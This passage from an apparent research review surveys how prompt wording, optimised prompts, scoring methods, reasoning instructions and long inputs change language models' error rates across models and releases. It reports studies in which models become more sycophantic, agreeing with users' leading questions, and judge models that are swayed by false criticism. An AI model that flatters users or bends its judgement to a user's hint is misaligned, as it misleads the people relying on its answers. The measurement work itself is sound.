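Typing errors and quotation marks have the same average multiplier over the eight models, 1.29, but this average is a much better guide to the effect on a new model for typing errors. If the eight models were independent draws from one population with normally distributed multipliers, the 95% prediction interval for a new model would be 1.03 to 1.55 for typing errors and 0.72 to 1.85 for quotation marks. The interval for typing errors is entirely above 1, which supports a prediction of harm, but the interval for quotation marks includes values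 below 1, so they could help a new model even though they harmed every model in the table. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because three of the models are Qwen and three are Llama.

The multipliers for typing errors also appear to cluster by family, at 1.38 to 1.41 for Qwen and 1.16 to 1.22 for Llama. Part of this pattern comes from the Llama models' higher baseline error rates. With typing errors, the two large Llama models lost about 11% of their correct answers, which is within the Qwen models' range of 9% to 12%. Only Llama 3.1 8B fell outside that range, with a loss of 21%.

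A multiplier can change within a single model too. When the prompt included worked examples, the multiplier for typing errors on Qwen 3 32B rose from 1.41 to 1.83, a bigger change than the gap between Qwen and Llama. Romanou and colleagues also applied pairs of alterations to Qwen 3 8B on MMLU. Most pairs reduced accuracy more than one alteration alone, some cut it by up to about 45%, and the order of the two alterations affected the result. A risk model that multiplies two separate factors would not account for order.

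The effect also depends on the type of task. On HumanEval, damaged words in the prompt made the tested models fail almost completely, because they copied the damage into their programs, which then would not run. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 3 32B lost considerable accuracy, while Llama 3.3 70B held up well and improved with some alterations. Small differences in the table deserve little weight because Romanou and colleagues ran each test once. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its multipliers may differ at other settings.

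### Are larger models less sensitive?

An analyst could treat an old multiplier as an upper limit for a larger model if sensitivity to wording fell steadily with model size, but the evidence for this from He and colleagues is mixed. GPT-4 gave the same answer in different formats more often than GPT-3.5 did. However, the two models differed in generation as well as size, and GPT-4 also had the largest single drop, with JSON on HumanEval.

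Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, looked for the trend in ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's wording spread over four prompt variants on five benchmarks, with 500 questions per variant. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the rank correlation between size and spread was +0.26 (p = 0.47), so larger models tended, if anything, to have wider spreads. The correlations on the other four benchmarks ranged from −0.24 to +0.47. None of the five was statistically significant.

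With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so Karmakar and Chatterjee could easily have missed a moderate trend. Their sample also provides no evidence about models a hundred times larger. Among small models, however, it does show that size predicts spread poorly. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a spread of 8 points on SST-2, while Mistral 7B had a spread of 50 points.

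A model with a narrow spread on one task could have a wide spread on another. Qwen 2.5 3B had the narrowest spread of the ten models on SST-2, at 3 points, but a spread of 61 points on AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story.

Researchers have done less of this work with alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as dishonesty or sycophancy. In one small trial in 2026, 14 models responded to many rewordings of seven prompts, and neither the kind of rewording nor the model's general capability consistently predicted the change in behaviour. However, presenting a situation as hypothetical made the models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones. Seven prompts are too few to say whether this would hold more widely.

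### Prompts optimised on another model

Prompt optimisation is a second way to test whether effects carry over. A program searches for the instructions and worked examples that give one model its best score, and researchers then run that prompt unchanged on other models. The operating condition is the use of the optimised prompt instead of the plain one. Because the search selected the prompt for its benefit to one model, the benefit may well be smaller on others.

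In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) took the best prompt found for each of seven models and tested it on the other models in a group of eight, using 559 chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairs, fell in 16 and did not change in two.

That is better than expected by chance, but the pairs are not independent, and seven of the 31 gains came from one prompt. The search had produced that prompt for Jev 1.13, a service that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, and it improved all seven other models by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. Without that prompt, the count is 24 gains and 16 losses. The plain prompt was only a single sentence asking for the best move, so almost any sensible chess advice might have improved on it.

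A prompt's gain on the model it was optimised for did not predict its gain on other models. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. The prompt optimised for Jev, one of the weakest models in the group, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any prompt optimised for DeepSeek itself had done on average. These gains are small when expressed as error-rate multipliers. DeepSeek's error rate fell from 85.5% to 82.4%, a multiplier of 0.96.

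Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its score on the same puzzles they used to test transfer. This exaggerates the gain on the original model, because a lucky run can help a prompt get chosen. It may also slightly exaggerate the transfer if some prompts happened to suit those puzzles.

Shortened prompts also transfer to some models better than others. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) cut worked examples down to the parts that a model needed to keep producing the same output, removing 65% of the characters on average. Short prompts made for some of their six models also worked on other models, and some models could use the short prompts made for most of the others. Transfer depended on both the model a prompt was shortened for and the model it was then used on, so a single portability figure for each prompt would not be enough.

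### When the scoring causes the effect

Some apparent sensitivity to prompt format comes from the scoring. A program usually marks the answers, and it may mark a correct answer wrong because the answer is in an unexpected form. A new prompt that changes how a model writes its answers can therefore raise the measured error rate even though the answers are as good as before.

In one example, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering school science questions from ARC-Challenge, but their program read only the first character of the output. Models often began with a word such as "Let" or "First", so the program marked them wrong regardless of their final answer. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. When they searched the same outputs for the final answer, accuracy rose to 76%. When they had each model finish its output with a single letter, accuracy reached 81%.

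As multipliers on the error rate, these results are 4.2 with the original scoring, 1.2 with the search and 0.94 with the forced letter. The scoring method therefore changed both the size and the direction of the effect. All five models, from five families, showed the large drop because they were graded with the same faulty scorer. Their agreement could easily be mistaken for a condition effect that carries over well.

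Scores far below guessing are a sign of this problem. One of the ten models in the audit, a version of DeepSeek-R1, had a wording spread of 92 points on SST-2, so it scored at most 8% with its worst wording on a task with two possible answers. In *Brittlebench*, quotation marks and worked examples together cut Llama 3.1 8B's score to 11% on questions that mostly had four or five options. A model that could no longer work out the answers would still score about as well as guessing, so many of these outputs probably contained no answer that the program could read.

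Better scoring reduces the spread but does not remove it. Sclar and colleagues scored their models by exact matching, which required the output to begin with the right answer, and by probability ranking. Ranking took whichever valid answer the model gave the highest probability, so no answer could be unreadable. The median spread was 12 to 28 points under exact matching, depending on the model, and 7.5 points under ranking. Changing one detail of the format moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases under exact matching and in 11% under ranking.

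The better format could also differ between the two scoring methods. On a task of sorting passages by type of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under ranking but lowered it from 61% to 33% under exact matching. Ranking has its own distortions, so an analyst can't treat its result as the true score.

Several of the other results do not depend on reading a written answer. Jev can only choose a legal move, yet its accuracy on the chess puzzles rose from 7.3% to 9.3% with the best optimisation method. Chlenski and colleagues used the probabilities of yes and no, and still found that the effects of deletions differed between models. Vera Zúñiga set no task and measured how often a model settles into repeating one token (a word or part of a word) when its input is limited to the last two tokens of its own output. Adding the same nine-token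 text in front made this repetition much rarer in four small models and nearly universal in two. The setting is very artificial, and the effect largely vanishes when the limit is raised to 16 tokens, but it shows that models can respond in opposite ways to the same added text even when there is no answer to mark.

In a risk model, an unreadable answer may count as a real failure. If a hospital's software reads only the first character of a model's output, a correct answer that appears later is as useless as a wrong one. The multiplier then describes the model and the software together, and replacing either can change it. The analyst should score the tests with the same software that will read the answers in practice, and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

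### What a single date cannot separate

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 8B differ in developer, size, training data and post-training, and any of these could explain why quotation marks hurt one model's performance so much more than the other's. An average over such models mixes all these differences together, so it may not reflect how a customer's current model differs from its replacement.

A few pairs of models differ mainly in one respect. Llama 2 7B and 13B differ mainly in size, and the two versions of Falcon 7B differ in instruction tuning. The models in these pairs still agreed on which of two formats was better only 57% and 61% of the time, respectively, so the ranking of formats can change even between models from the same developer. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same size and developer, and their multipliers for typing errors are nearly equal, but an added explanation helped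 the first and harmed the second. This is only one pair of releases, and changes between releases need their own experiments.

*Brittlebench* also covers too few families to show whether a multiplier varies more between families than within them, which would require several models from each of many families. Its main test has four families, two of them represented by a single model. Adding more questions would make each multiplier more precise but would do little to help predict the multiplier for a new family. All the models worked without tools, and wording may affect a model more or less if it can look things up or check its work.

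## Experiments on successive releases: prompting techniques and sensitivity to wording

Researchers test how the effect of an operating condition changes between releases by running the same prompts on older and newer models from the same family. Researchers asked a broader question about OpenAI's API updates in 2023, which was whether the answers themselves had changed. The effects of some prompts have faded as models improved. For example, newer models often gain less from instructions such as "think step by step". Other effects have grown or changed direction.

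### Five prompts on three pairs of models

*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) is the most direct test. It compared an older and a newer model in each of three families: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and Mistral 7B and Mistral Large. The models had to write Python functions from real open-source projects, and a function counted as correct if it passed a set of tests.

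Each model attempted every function three times with each of five prompts. The plain prompt, used as the baseline, gave only the task. A *few-shot* prompt added two examples of inputs and outputs. A *chain-of-thought* prompt told the model to explain its answer step by step. *Contrastive chain of thought* added two correct explanations and two wrong ones to that instruction, and an adapted form of *program of thought* told the model to express its reasoning steps in code. Rudyk and colleagues started with 218 tasks and kept 195, after dropping 23 on which at least one output had no code, ran out of space or repeated itself endlessly.

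Each gain below is a percentage of the tasks that the model solved with the plain prompt. The gain from few-shot examples fell from 10.2% with GPT-3.5 to 2.8% with GPT-4o, but rose from −5.5% with Qwen2 to 2.4% with Qwen2.5. The gain from chain of thought fell from 10.0% to −3.8% between the two Mistral models.

A risk model needs failures rather than successes. Adding up the failures over the three runs gives these multipliers:

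| Model | Baseline error rate | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Contrastive chain of thought | Program of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.1% | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2 7B | 63.1% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.7% | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Mistral Large | 59.3% | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.03 |

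Few-shot examples reduced GPT-3.5's errors by about 7% but GPT-4o's by only 2%. They increased Qwen2's errors by 3% and reduced Qwen2.5's by 1%. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently across releases in each family, with newer GPT models needing the techniques less and Qwen models still responding to them. The few-shot results are consistent with this, but contrastive chain of thought helped GPT-4o at least as much as it helped GPT-3.5.

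Five of the twelve effects changed direction between the older and the newer model, although one of these, program of thought on Qwen, began as a benefit of only one more correct answer out of 585. None of the twelve multipliers changed by more than about 8%. An effect can therefore change direction while its multiplier stays within 10% of its earlier value. This happens when the multiplier is close to 1, because a small change then turns help into harm. The change of direction matters to someone choosing a prompt, but hardly at all to a risk analyst. An analyst who applied Mistral 7B's chain-of-thought multiplier to Mistral Large would have predicted an error rate of 56.2%, compared with a true rate of 60.9%.

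The multipliers may be close to 1 partly because many of the functions depend on code elsewhere in the project. Instructions about how to reason cannot supply code that the model has not seen.

### How much of the change is noise?

Each of these changes amounts to a few tasks. Few-shot examples helped GPT-3.5 solve about eight more tasks and GPT-4o about two more, a difference of six tasks in 195. The change for Qwen was also about six tasks, and the effect of chain of thought for Mistral changed by about ten.

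Separate runs of the same model sometimes differed by as much. With few-shot examples, Qwen2.5 solved five more tasks in the first run, one more in the second and one fewer in the third. With contrastive chain of thought, Mistral 7B solved three fewer tasks in its first run but seven and nine more in the others.

Three runs also provide much less information than three times as many tasks would. The models ran at a low temperature, a setting that makes output less random, so they often gave the same answers from run to run. GPT-4o solved 423 of the 975 combinations of task and prompt in its first run, and only 434 in at least one of the three runs. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of tasks. If adding examples changed the result on 20 of the 195 tasks for each model, some for better and some for worse, the standard error of each model's net gain would be about 4.5 tasks,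 and that of the difference between two models' gains would be about 6.3. Chance alone could then easily make two models' gains differ by six tasks.

An earlier result for GPT-4o makes the finding about GPT look even weaker. Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated a 2025 study by Khojah and colleagues, who had given GPT-4o the same tasks. On the 195 tasks that both studies can use, Khojah and colleagues' data show GPT-4o solving 47.7% with the plain prompt and 51.6% with few-shot examples. The examples therefore multiplied its error rate by 0.93, the same as for GPT-3.5 in the newer study. The benefit of examples either shrank by about 70% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o or did not shrink at all, depending on which measurement of GPT-4o one uses.

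Some pairs also represent an ordinary update better than others. Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral 7B has 7 billion, so the change in the effect of chain of thought could be due to size rather than version. Unlike Mistral Large, Mistral 7B also needed special markers around its prompts. OpenAI released other models between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Only the Qwen models are adjacent versions of the same size, and their changes are too small to establish a trend.

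### Step-by-step instructions and reasoning models

There is better evidence that chain-of-thought instructions help less when a model already reasons without being told to. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions. They asked each question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and 25 times with an instruction to think step by step.

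The step-by-step instruction raised average performance by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which are not reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). It raised performance by only 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, which are reasoning models, and reduced it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a reasoning model. The effect was therefore nearly the same for o3-mini and its successor, o4-mini, but changed from a gain to a loss between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

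The reversal is partly due to a change in the baseline. An instruction to answer directly stops an ordinary model from working through the problem, so the experiment compares reasoning with no reasoning. A reasoning model given the same instruction may still reason before it answers, in which case the experiment compares two amounts of reasoning. Meincke and colleagues also found that many ordinary models reason in steps without instructions on how to answer, so the gains for those models would have been smaller too if the baseline had included no instruction.

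The result also depends on how reliable the answers must be. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts, step-by-step prompting raised Sonnet 3.5's score by 10.1% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 13.1% on this measure, compared with 3.3% on average. Step-by-step prompting can therefore help with hard questions while causing occasional mistakes on easy ones. An analyst concerned about rare failures could need a multiplier above 1 for a technique that improves the average.

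Worked examples can do more harm than a short instruction. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems: Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics; Qwen2.5 7B, a general model with improved reasoning; and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model without that specialisation. Compared with giving the problem alone, adding eight worked solutions from the dataset and instructions on the answer format raised the error rate from 16.2% to 25.8% for Mathstral (a multiplier of 1.6) and from 11.4% to 17.3% for Qwen (1.5), but lowered it from 32.7% to 20.7% for Llama (0.63).

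Pushkin and colleagues suggest that such examples both guide and distract a model, and that one that already writes good solutions doesn't need the guidance but still has to adapt to someone else's style. Consistent with this, examples Qwen had written itself slightly reduced its error rate. Mathstral's own examples did far less harm than those from the dataset, though it did no better with them than with the problem alone.

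As with the science questions, scoring can distort the result. With one example and no format instructions, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer format. A second request for the model's final answer raised the score for the same solutions to 86.9%, and the multiplier fell from 8.5 to 1.15.

The three models come from different developers and all date from 2024, although the study's title refers to models improving. The results show that an effect can depend on how a model was trained, so it could plausibly change between releases, but they don't demonstrate such a change. The task also matters greatly. Examples left Qwen2.5 7B's error rate almost unchanged on the coding tasks but raised it by about half in this mathematics test, although the examples took different forms.

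Adding "Let's think step by step" still helped all three models. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points each for Mathstral and Qwen, which Pushkin and colleagues call marginal, but this removed 14% of Mathstral's errors and 20% of Qwen's, more than any technique achieved in the coding experiment. A small gain in accuracy can still matter in a risk model if the baseline error rate is low.

### Do newer models ignore irrelevant changes?

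In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, who work at or with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested fifteen OpenAI models in three sizes and five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Each model chose between a fixed number of tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers varied the fixed amount from 5 to 15 to estimate the *certainty equivalent*, the amount at which a model is indifferent between the two options.

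They then changed details that should not affect the choice: the answer format, the order of the options, whether the model saw all the fixed amounts together or separately, and whether it explained its thinking first. The spread in the certainty equivalent generally fell from one generation to the next, but not for the two smaller sizes of GPT-5.4, and Mikaelson and colleagues have no explanation for this exception. Larger models had smaller spreads. The variation between repeated runs of the same prompt also fell in most steps between generations, but not from the mini version of GPT-5.4 to that of GPT-5.6.

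The researchers reworded the question itself only for four newer models from different developers, not for the fifteen earlier ones. The four models answered 37 rewritten versions of the prompt and 31 versions with an extra sentence, such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the answer. These changes made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was much more sensitive, and its certainty equivalent ranged over about 0.9 tokens for each kind of change, even after the researchers excluded the most extreme fifth of the versions. Showing the amounts together instead of separately moved its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens.

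One sentence in the paper describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than its rivals, but the scores show the opposite. They are standard deviations and ranges, so a higher score means less stability, and Opus 5 has the highest score on every measure. Evidently, a recent and capable model can still be sensitive to wording.

Mikaelson and colleagues plausibly attribute the trend at OpenAI to newer models increasingly calculating the gamble's expected value, which is 10 tokens. That calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. Older models came closer to that answer when they saw all the amounts together or explained their thinking, both of which make the calculation easier. The researchers also found very stable choices in some scenarios where models avoided risk, such as one in which a bridge would close if a number fell too low. Stability may therefore depend on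 whether a model applies one clear rule. If so, the same model could become sensitive to wording again on a task without an obvious rule.

The researchers also tested larger stakes by raising the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality. GPT-5.6 Sol had been unaffected by nearly every irrelevant change, but it became about 8% more cautious than a risk-neutral gambler. The two Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash also became more cautious as the stakes rose. The more advanced models were thus more sensitive to this condition. That sensitivity may be desirable, but it means an analyst can't assume that a model whose answers stay stable when a question is reworded will also be unaffected by other conditions.

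These gambles have no correct answers, so they can't provide error-rate multipliers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the success rates of 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents that use tools to complete tasks. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways to imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. *Prompt robustness* was the success rate on the rewritten tasks divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1.

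The latest models generally improved a little on this measure. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but several lost much more on GAIA, which requires open-ended research on the web. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misunderstanding does limited damage in customer service because the agent has few valid actions, whereas on the web it can send the agent on an entirely different search. The τ-bench results are also less precise, because the researchers used only the 26 tasks without known errors, and each task is worth nearly four percentage points.

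The multiplier can worsen even when prompt robustness improves slightly. If robustness stays at 0.95, for example, the multiplier rises from 1.05 to 1.45 when success on the original tasks improves from 50% to 90%. Robustness is also capped at 1, so it can't register any benefit from rewording or show whether an effect has changed direction.

### An effect that passed through zero

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, the effect of adding "right?" to a question changed direction and then grew. If better models simply learned to ignore irrelevant wording, the effect should have approached zero and stayed there.

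The test uses decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. The model answers a neutral question and leading versions that invite agreement, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" Across the leading versions, the user favours each option in turn. The effect is the change from the neutral question to the leading one in how often the model endorses the favoured option.

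When the user added the tag, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement rate rose by 4 points. The rate fell by 8 points for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, 16 for GPT-4.1, 18 for GPT-5.4, and 28 for both GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. In the Claude family, it rose by 7 points for Claude 3 Haiku but fell by 12 for Opus 4.1, 42 for Opus 4.6, 32 for Fable 5, and 39 for Sonnet 5.5. In five of six families, the effect was zero or positive in the oldest release and negative in the newest.

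A researcher who compared only GPT-3.5 Turbo with the models released just after it would have seen a small effect of uncertain direction and might have concluded that the effect was disappearing. The change from +13.5% to −3.3% between the two versions of Gemini Flash could be part of a longer trend or a single reversal, and two releases are too few to tell which.

The change across releases depended on how the question was worded. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that, in the same test on 45 models, nearly all models still go along with a tentative suggestion, while newer ones resist a confident one. The condition "the user hints at an answer" is therefore too broad for a single multiplier.

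The trend is unlikely to be a quirk of one family, since it remains when the researchers leave out any one family, replace the option names with letters or repeat the test. Its cause is less clear because the older models in each family are also weaker, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* acknowledges that release date and capability cannot be separated. Reasoning alone does not explain the trend, since GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model but resists the tag, while DeepSeek V3.2 can reason but agrees 21 points more often.

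The results also measure how often the model agrees with users, not how often it is wrong. A model that resists confident suggestions will make more mistakes if users are usually right and fewer if they are usually wrong. An analyst would have to know how often users are right before turning the effect into a multiplier, and that rate could differ between two hospitals using the same release.

### A small update that broke one prompt

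The clearest case of an effect growing between adjacent releases involves a *judge model*, a language model that scores texts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave machine learning research proposals to older and newer versions of three open-weight models. Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 have the same number of parameters, so comparing them avoids the size difference that complicates the coding study's Mistral pair.

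With the original prompt, Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It wrote a different justification for each proposal and could list their defects, so it had read them but failed at the final step of turning its assessment into a number. The scores did not cluster in this way when Zhang and Yang used the two versions to review computer code.

They then reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and tested versions 3.1 and 3.2 on 48 proposals. The standard deviation of version 3.1's scores barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.87. Version 3.2's rose from 0.31 to 0.53, and the gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals grew from 0.24 to 0.92. Testing version 3.1 on several wordings would have given no warning that version 3.2 was so sensitive to them. Changing the temperature hardly affected the collapse, so it was not just due to an unlucky setting.

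The update also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but this was only 14 points more than when Mistral Small 3.1 scored the same proposals twice. Scoring them again with the old version would therefore have produced most of that turnover.

In another of Zhang and Yang's tests, an effect shrank between releases in one model family but not in another. They took sound proposals and attached a list of defects that belonged to a different proposal. This lowered the scores Qwen 3.5 gave by 0.95 points, but those Qwen 3.6 gave by only 0.30. The scores from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 each fell by 0.27 points. Qwen 3.6 was thus better than Qwen 3.5 at disregarding false but authoritative-sounding criticism. Gemma 4 was no better at this than Gemma 3, despite being a full generation later and somewhat larger.

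These results matter even to analysts who don't use a model to make decisions, because many tests use a judge model to mark the answers. If the judge changes between two measurements, a multiplier can appear to change even though the model under test has stayed the same.

### When the test set-up matters more than the release

An effect can also look stable because the test is too small to detect a change. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) studied *position lock*, in which a model chooses the same answer letter even after the researcher swaps the options. They gave models 18 dilemmas with no correct answer, 40 times each, and counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders.

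Under one protocol, the locked share was 0.22 (four of 18 dilemmas) for Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and 0.17 (three of 18) for Opus 5. The similar shares suggest that the effect carries over, but a test with so few dilemmas could easily miss a halving of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for four locked dilemmas out of 18 is about 9% to 45%.

Some of the locked dilemmas may be due to chance rather than bias. A model with no preference between the options and no bias towards a letter would still appear locked on about a third of the dilemmas, because its most common letter would sometimes match by chance. Three or four matches out of 18 could come from a few dilemmas on which the model is nearly indifferent.

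How Won and colleagues accessed the model mattered much more than which release they tested. Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line program, on 39% through the ordinary API, and on 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on 100% through one client and on 22% through its API with reasoning. Opus 5 was locked on three of the 18 dilemmas in the four-model comparison, which used Korean prompts, but on none or one in another test, which used English prompts and a different reasoning setting.

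A customer who measured Opus 4.8 through the command-line program and Opus 5 through the API would therefore see a steep fall in position lock and might attribute it to the new release. For this reason, Won and colleagues do not combine results from different reasoning budgets. An update often changes the default reasoning setting along with the model, so a customer needs to measure the new release at its own default and at the setting closest to the old one.

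### Why some effects fade and others do not

The claim that effects fade is most convincing when a prompt asks for something newer models do anyway. For example, a step-by-step instruction adds little if the model already works through the problem. An analyst can check for this by reading the new model's answers to the plain prompt before running a full experiment. Examples that contain new information should stay useful longer. Rudyk and colleagues suggest this about contrastive chain of thought, although the differences they found are too small to confirm it.

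Irrelevant changes should also matter less when a newer model can calculate the answer. This explains the results for the gambles better than those for the tag questions, which require no calculation. A model's response to a confident user probably depends on what its developer rewarded in training. A developer who trains a model to stop flattering users may make it contradict them instead, and the next release may correct this or contradict users even more. Greater capability also doesn't guarantee that every part of a model improves, since the judge could describe defects but not score them.

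So an analyst can't use an old multiplier as an upper limit for the next release. An effect that shrinks in percentage points can still grow as a multiplier if the baseline error rate falls by a larger proportion. These results concern prompts. Long inputs need separate evidence because they give even a capable model more text to search.

A steady trend could be more useful than a constant multiplier, because analysts might use it to forecast the effect in a new release instead of assuming that the effect had stayed the same. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* reports that two models released during the tag-question study fell on the trend from earlier releases. Two successful predictions are encouraging but few, and the Claude results moved by 10 points against the trend between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. The forecasts were also for agreement with users,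 so a risk model would need a similar series for error rates, with the same tasks, scoring and reasoning settings for every release.

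## Benchmark curves across releases: long-context degradation

Long inputs raise the error rate of almost every model tested, so the direction of this effect carries over better than that of most prompt effects, but its size carries over poorly. In the broadest benchmark, models lost between 8.5% and 60.5% of their score when the range of input lengths grew, and the loss sometimes changed greatly from one release to the next. Comparing multipliers can also be misleading, because a newer model can have a smaller multiplier than its predecessor and still make more errors at every length.

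### How researchers measure the effect of length

Researchers give a model the same kind of task at several input lengths and plot its score against length. They count length in tokens, usually in thousands (K) or millions (M). A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it accepts. An analyst can calculate multipliers from such a curve by using a short length as the baseline.

Strictly, measuring the effect of an operating condition requires keeping the tasks the same, which many length benchmarks do only approximately. The cleanest method is to surround the same question with more irrelevant text. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does roughly this in one test, where a model has to find the relevant passages among distractors and the shorter versions contain fewer distractors. In another of its tests, a longer input means a larger graph, with more connections to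 follow. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) generates documents such as leases from a database of invented facts. A longer input contains more leases, so a question about one landlord's total rent can require finding more leases and adding up their rents. When longer inputs also make the task harder in this way, part of the measured effect comes from the added difficulty rather than from length itself.

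*ATLAS* is the broadest of these benchmarks. It covers 26 models and eight lengths, which double from 8K to 1M tokens. Seven kinds of task vary in length: retrieval, aggregation, reasoning, question answering, code, memory of a long conversation, and in-context learning, in which a model learns to classify items from labelled examples in the prompt. Huang and colleagues summarise each curve by its average height. If s₀ to sₙ are the scores at lengths L₀ to Lₙ, then

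average height = Σ (Lᵢ₊₁ − Lᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2, divided by (Lₙ − L₀)

They calculate this once for lengths up to 128K and once for lengths up to 1M. The *relative decay* is the drop from the first result to the second, as a share of the first. Because each length is double the previous one, the stretch from 512K to 1M is half the range, and only about 12% of the longer-range result comes from inputs below 128K.

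The overall *ATLAS* score understates the decay because one of its three components comes from fixed-length tests. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score fell by 8.5%, for example, but its results on the tasks that vary in length fell by 12% to 13%.

### Twenty-six models, up to a million tokens

Every model's overall score was lower for the longer range. The mean decay was 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest decay and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the largest, at 60.5%. On the same assumptions as for typing errors, the 95% confidence interval for the average decay is about 20% to 29%, but the prediction interval for a new model is about 1% to 47%. An analyst could therefore be fairly sure that a new model will score lower on long inputs, but could give only a very rough estimate of how much lower.

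The loss also depends on the task. GPT-5.2 lost 46% of its score on retrieval and 59% on question answering, but it scored 98 out of 100 on in-context learning across lengths up to 1M tokens. GLM-5 lost 81% on question answering and nothing on in-context learning. Nearly all the models lost little on code tasks.

Context windows probably explain some of these contrasts. When an input is too long for a model, Huang and colleagues cut text out of the middle. OpenAI lists a window of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5.2, so the model never received the longest inputs in full. The cut can remove the one passage a retrieval question depends on, but it leaves plenty of labelled examples to learn from. GLM-4.7's overall score also fell sharply, from 30.1 at 128K to 7.0 at 256K, and then barely changed up to 1M. Customers can foresee this kind of drop from the developer's specification, without an old multiplier.

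The reasoning models tended to decay less, but this may owe more to their being newer and more capable than to reasoning itself. Eleven of the 15 reasoning models had an overall decay below 25%, while the decay of the other models ranged from 19.8% to 60.5%. Huang and colleagues present this only as a correlation. When they tested three models both with and without reasoning, decay was higher with reasoning for Qwen3.5 (23% against 20%) and GLM-5 (31% against 25%), and lower only for Kimi K2.5 (27% against 32%). Reasoning did raise the scores of all three models over both ranges.

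### Neighbouring releases in ATLAS

The leaderboards contain nine pairs of neighbouring releases from the same family, with reasoning either on for both models or off for both. Decay fell in eight of the nine pairs and rose slightly in one, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5 without reasoning. The median change was about 5 percentage points. Decay typically differs by 9 or 10 points between two models picked at random from the 26, so a model's predecessor is a better guide to its decay than a random model. It is still not a reliable one, since decay fell by 17 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and by 36 points from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5.

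A risk model needs failure rates, which these scores only approximate because some of the tests give partial credit. The table below uses the *shortfall* (100 minus the score) on retrieval, aggregation and reasoning, the three kinds of task whose answers depend entirely on the input.

| Model | Shortfall, 8K–128K | Shortfall, 8K–1M | Ratio | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.0 | 41.3 | 3.4 | 29.3 |
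| GPT-5.4 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 2.5 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
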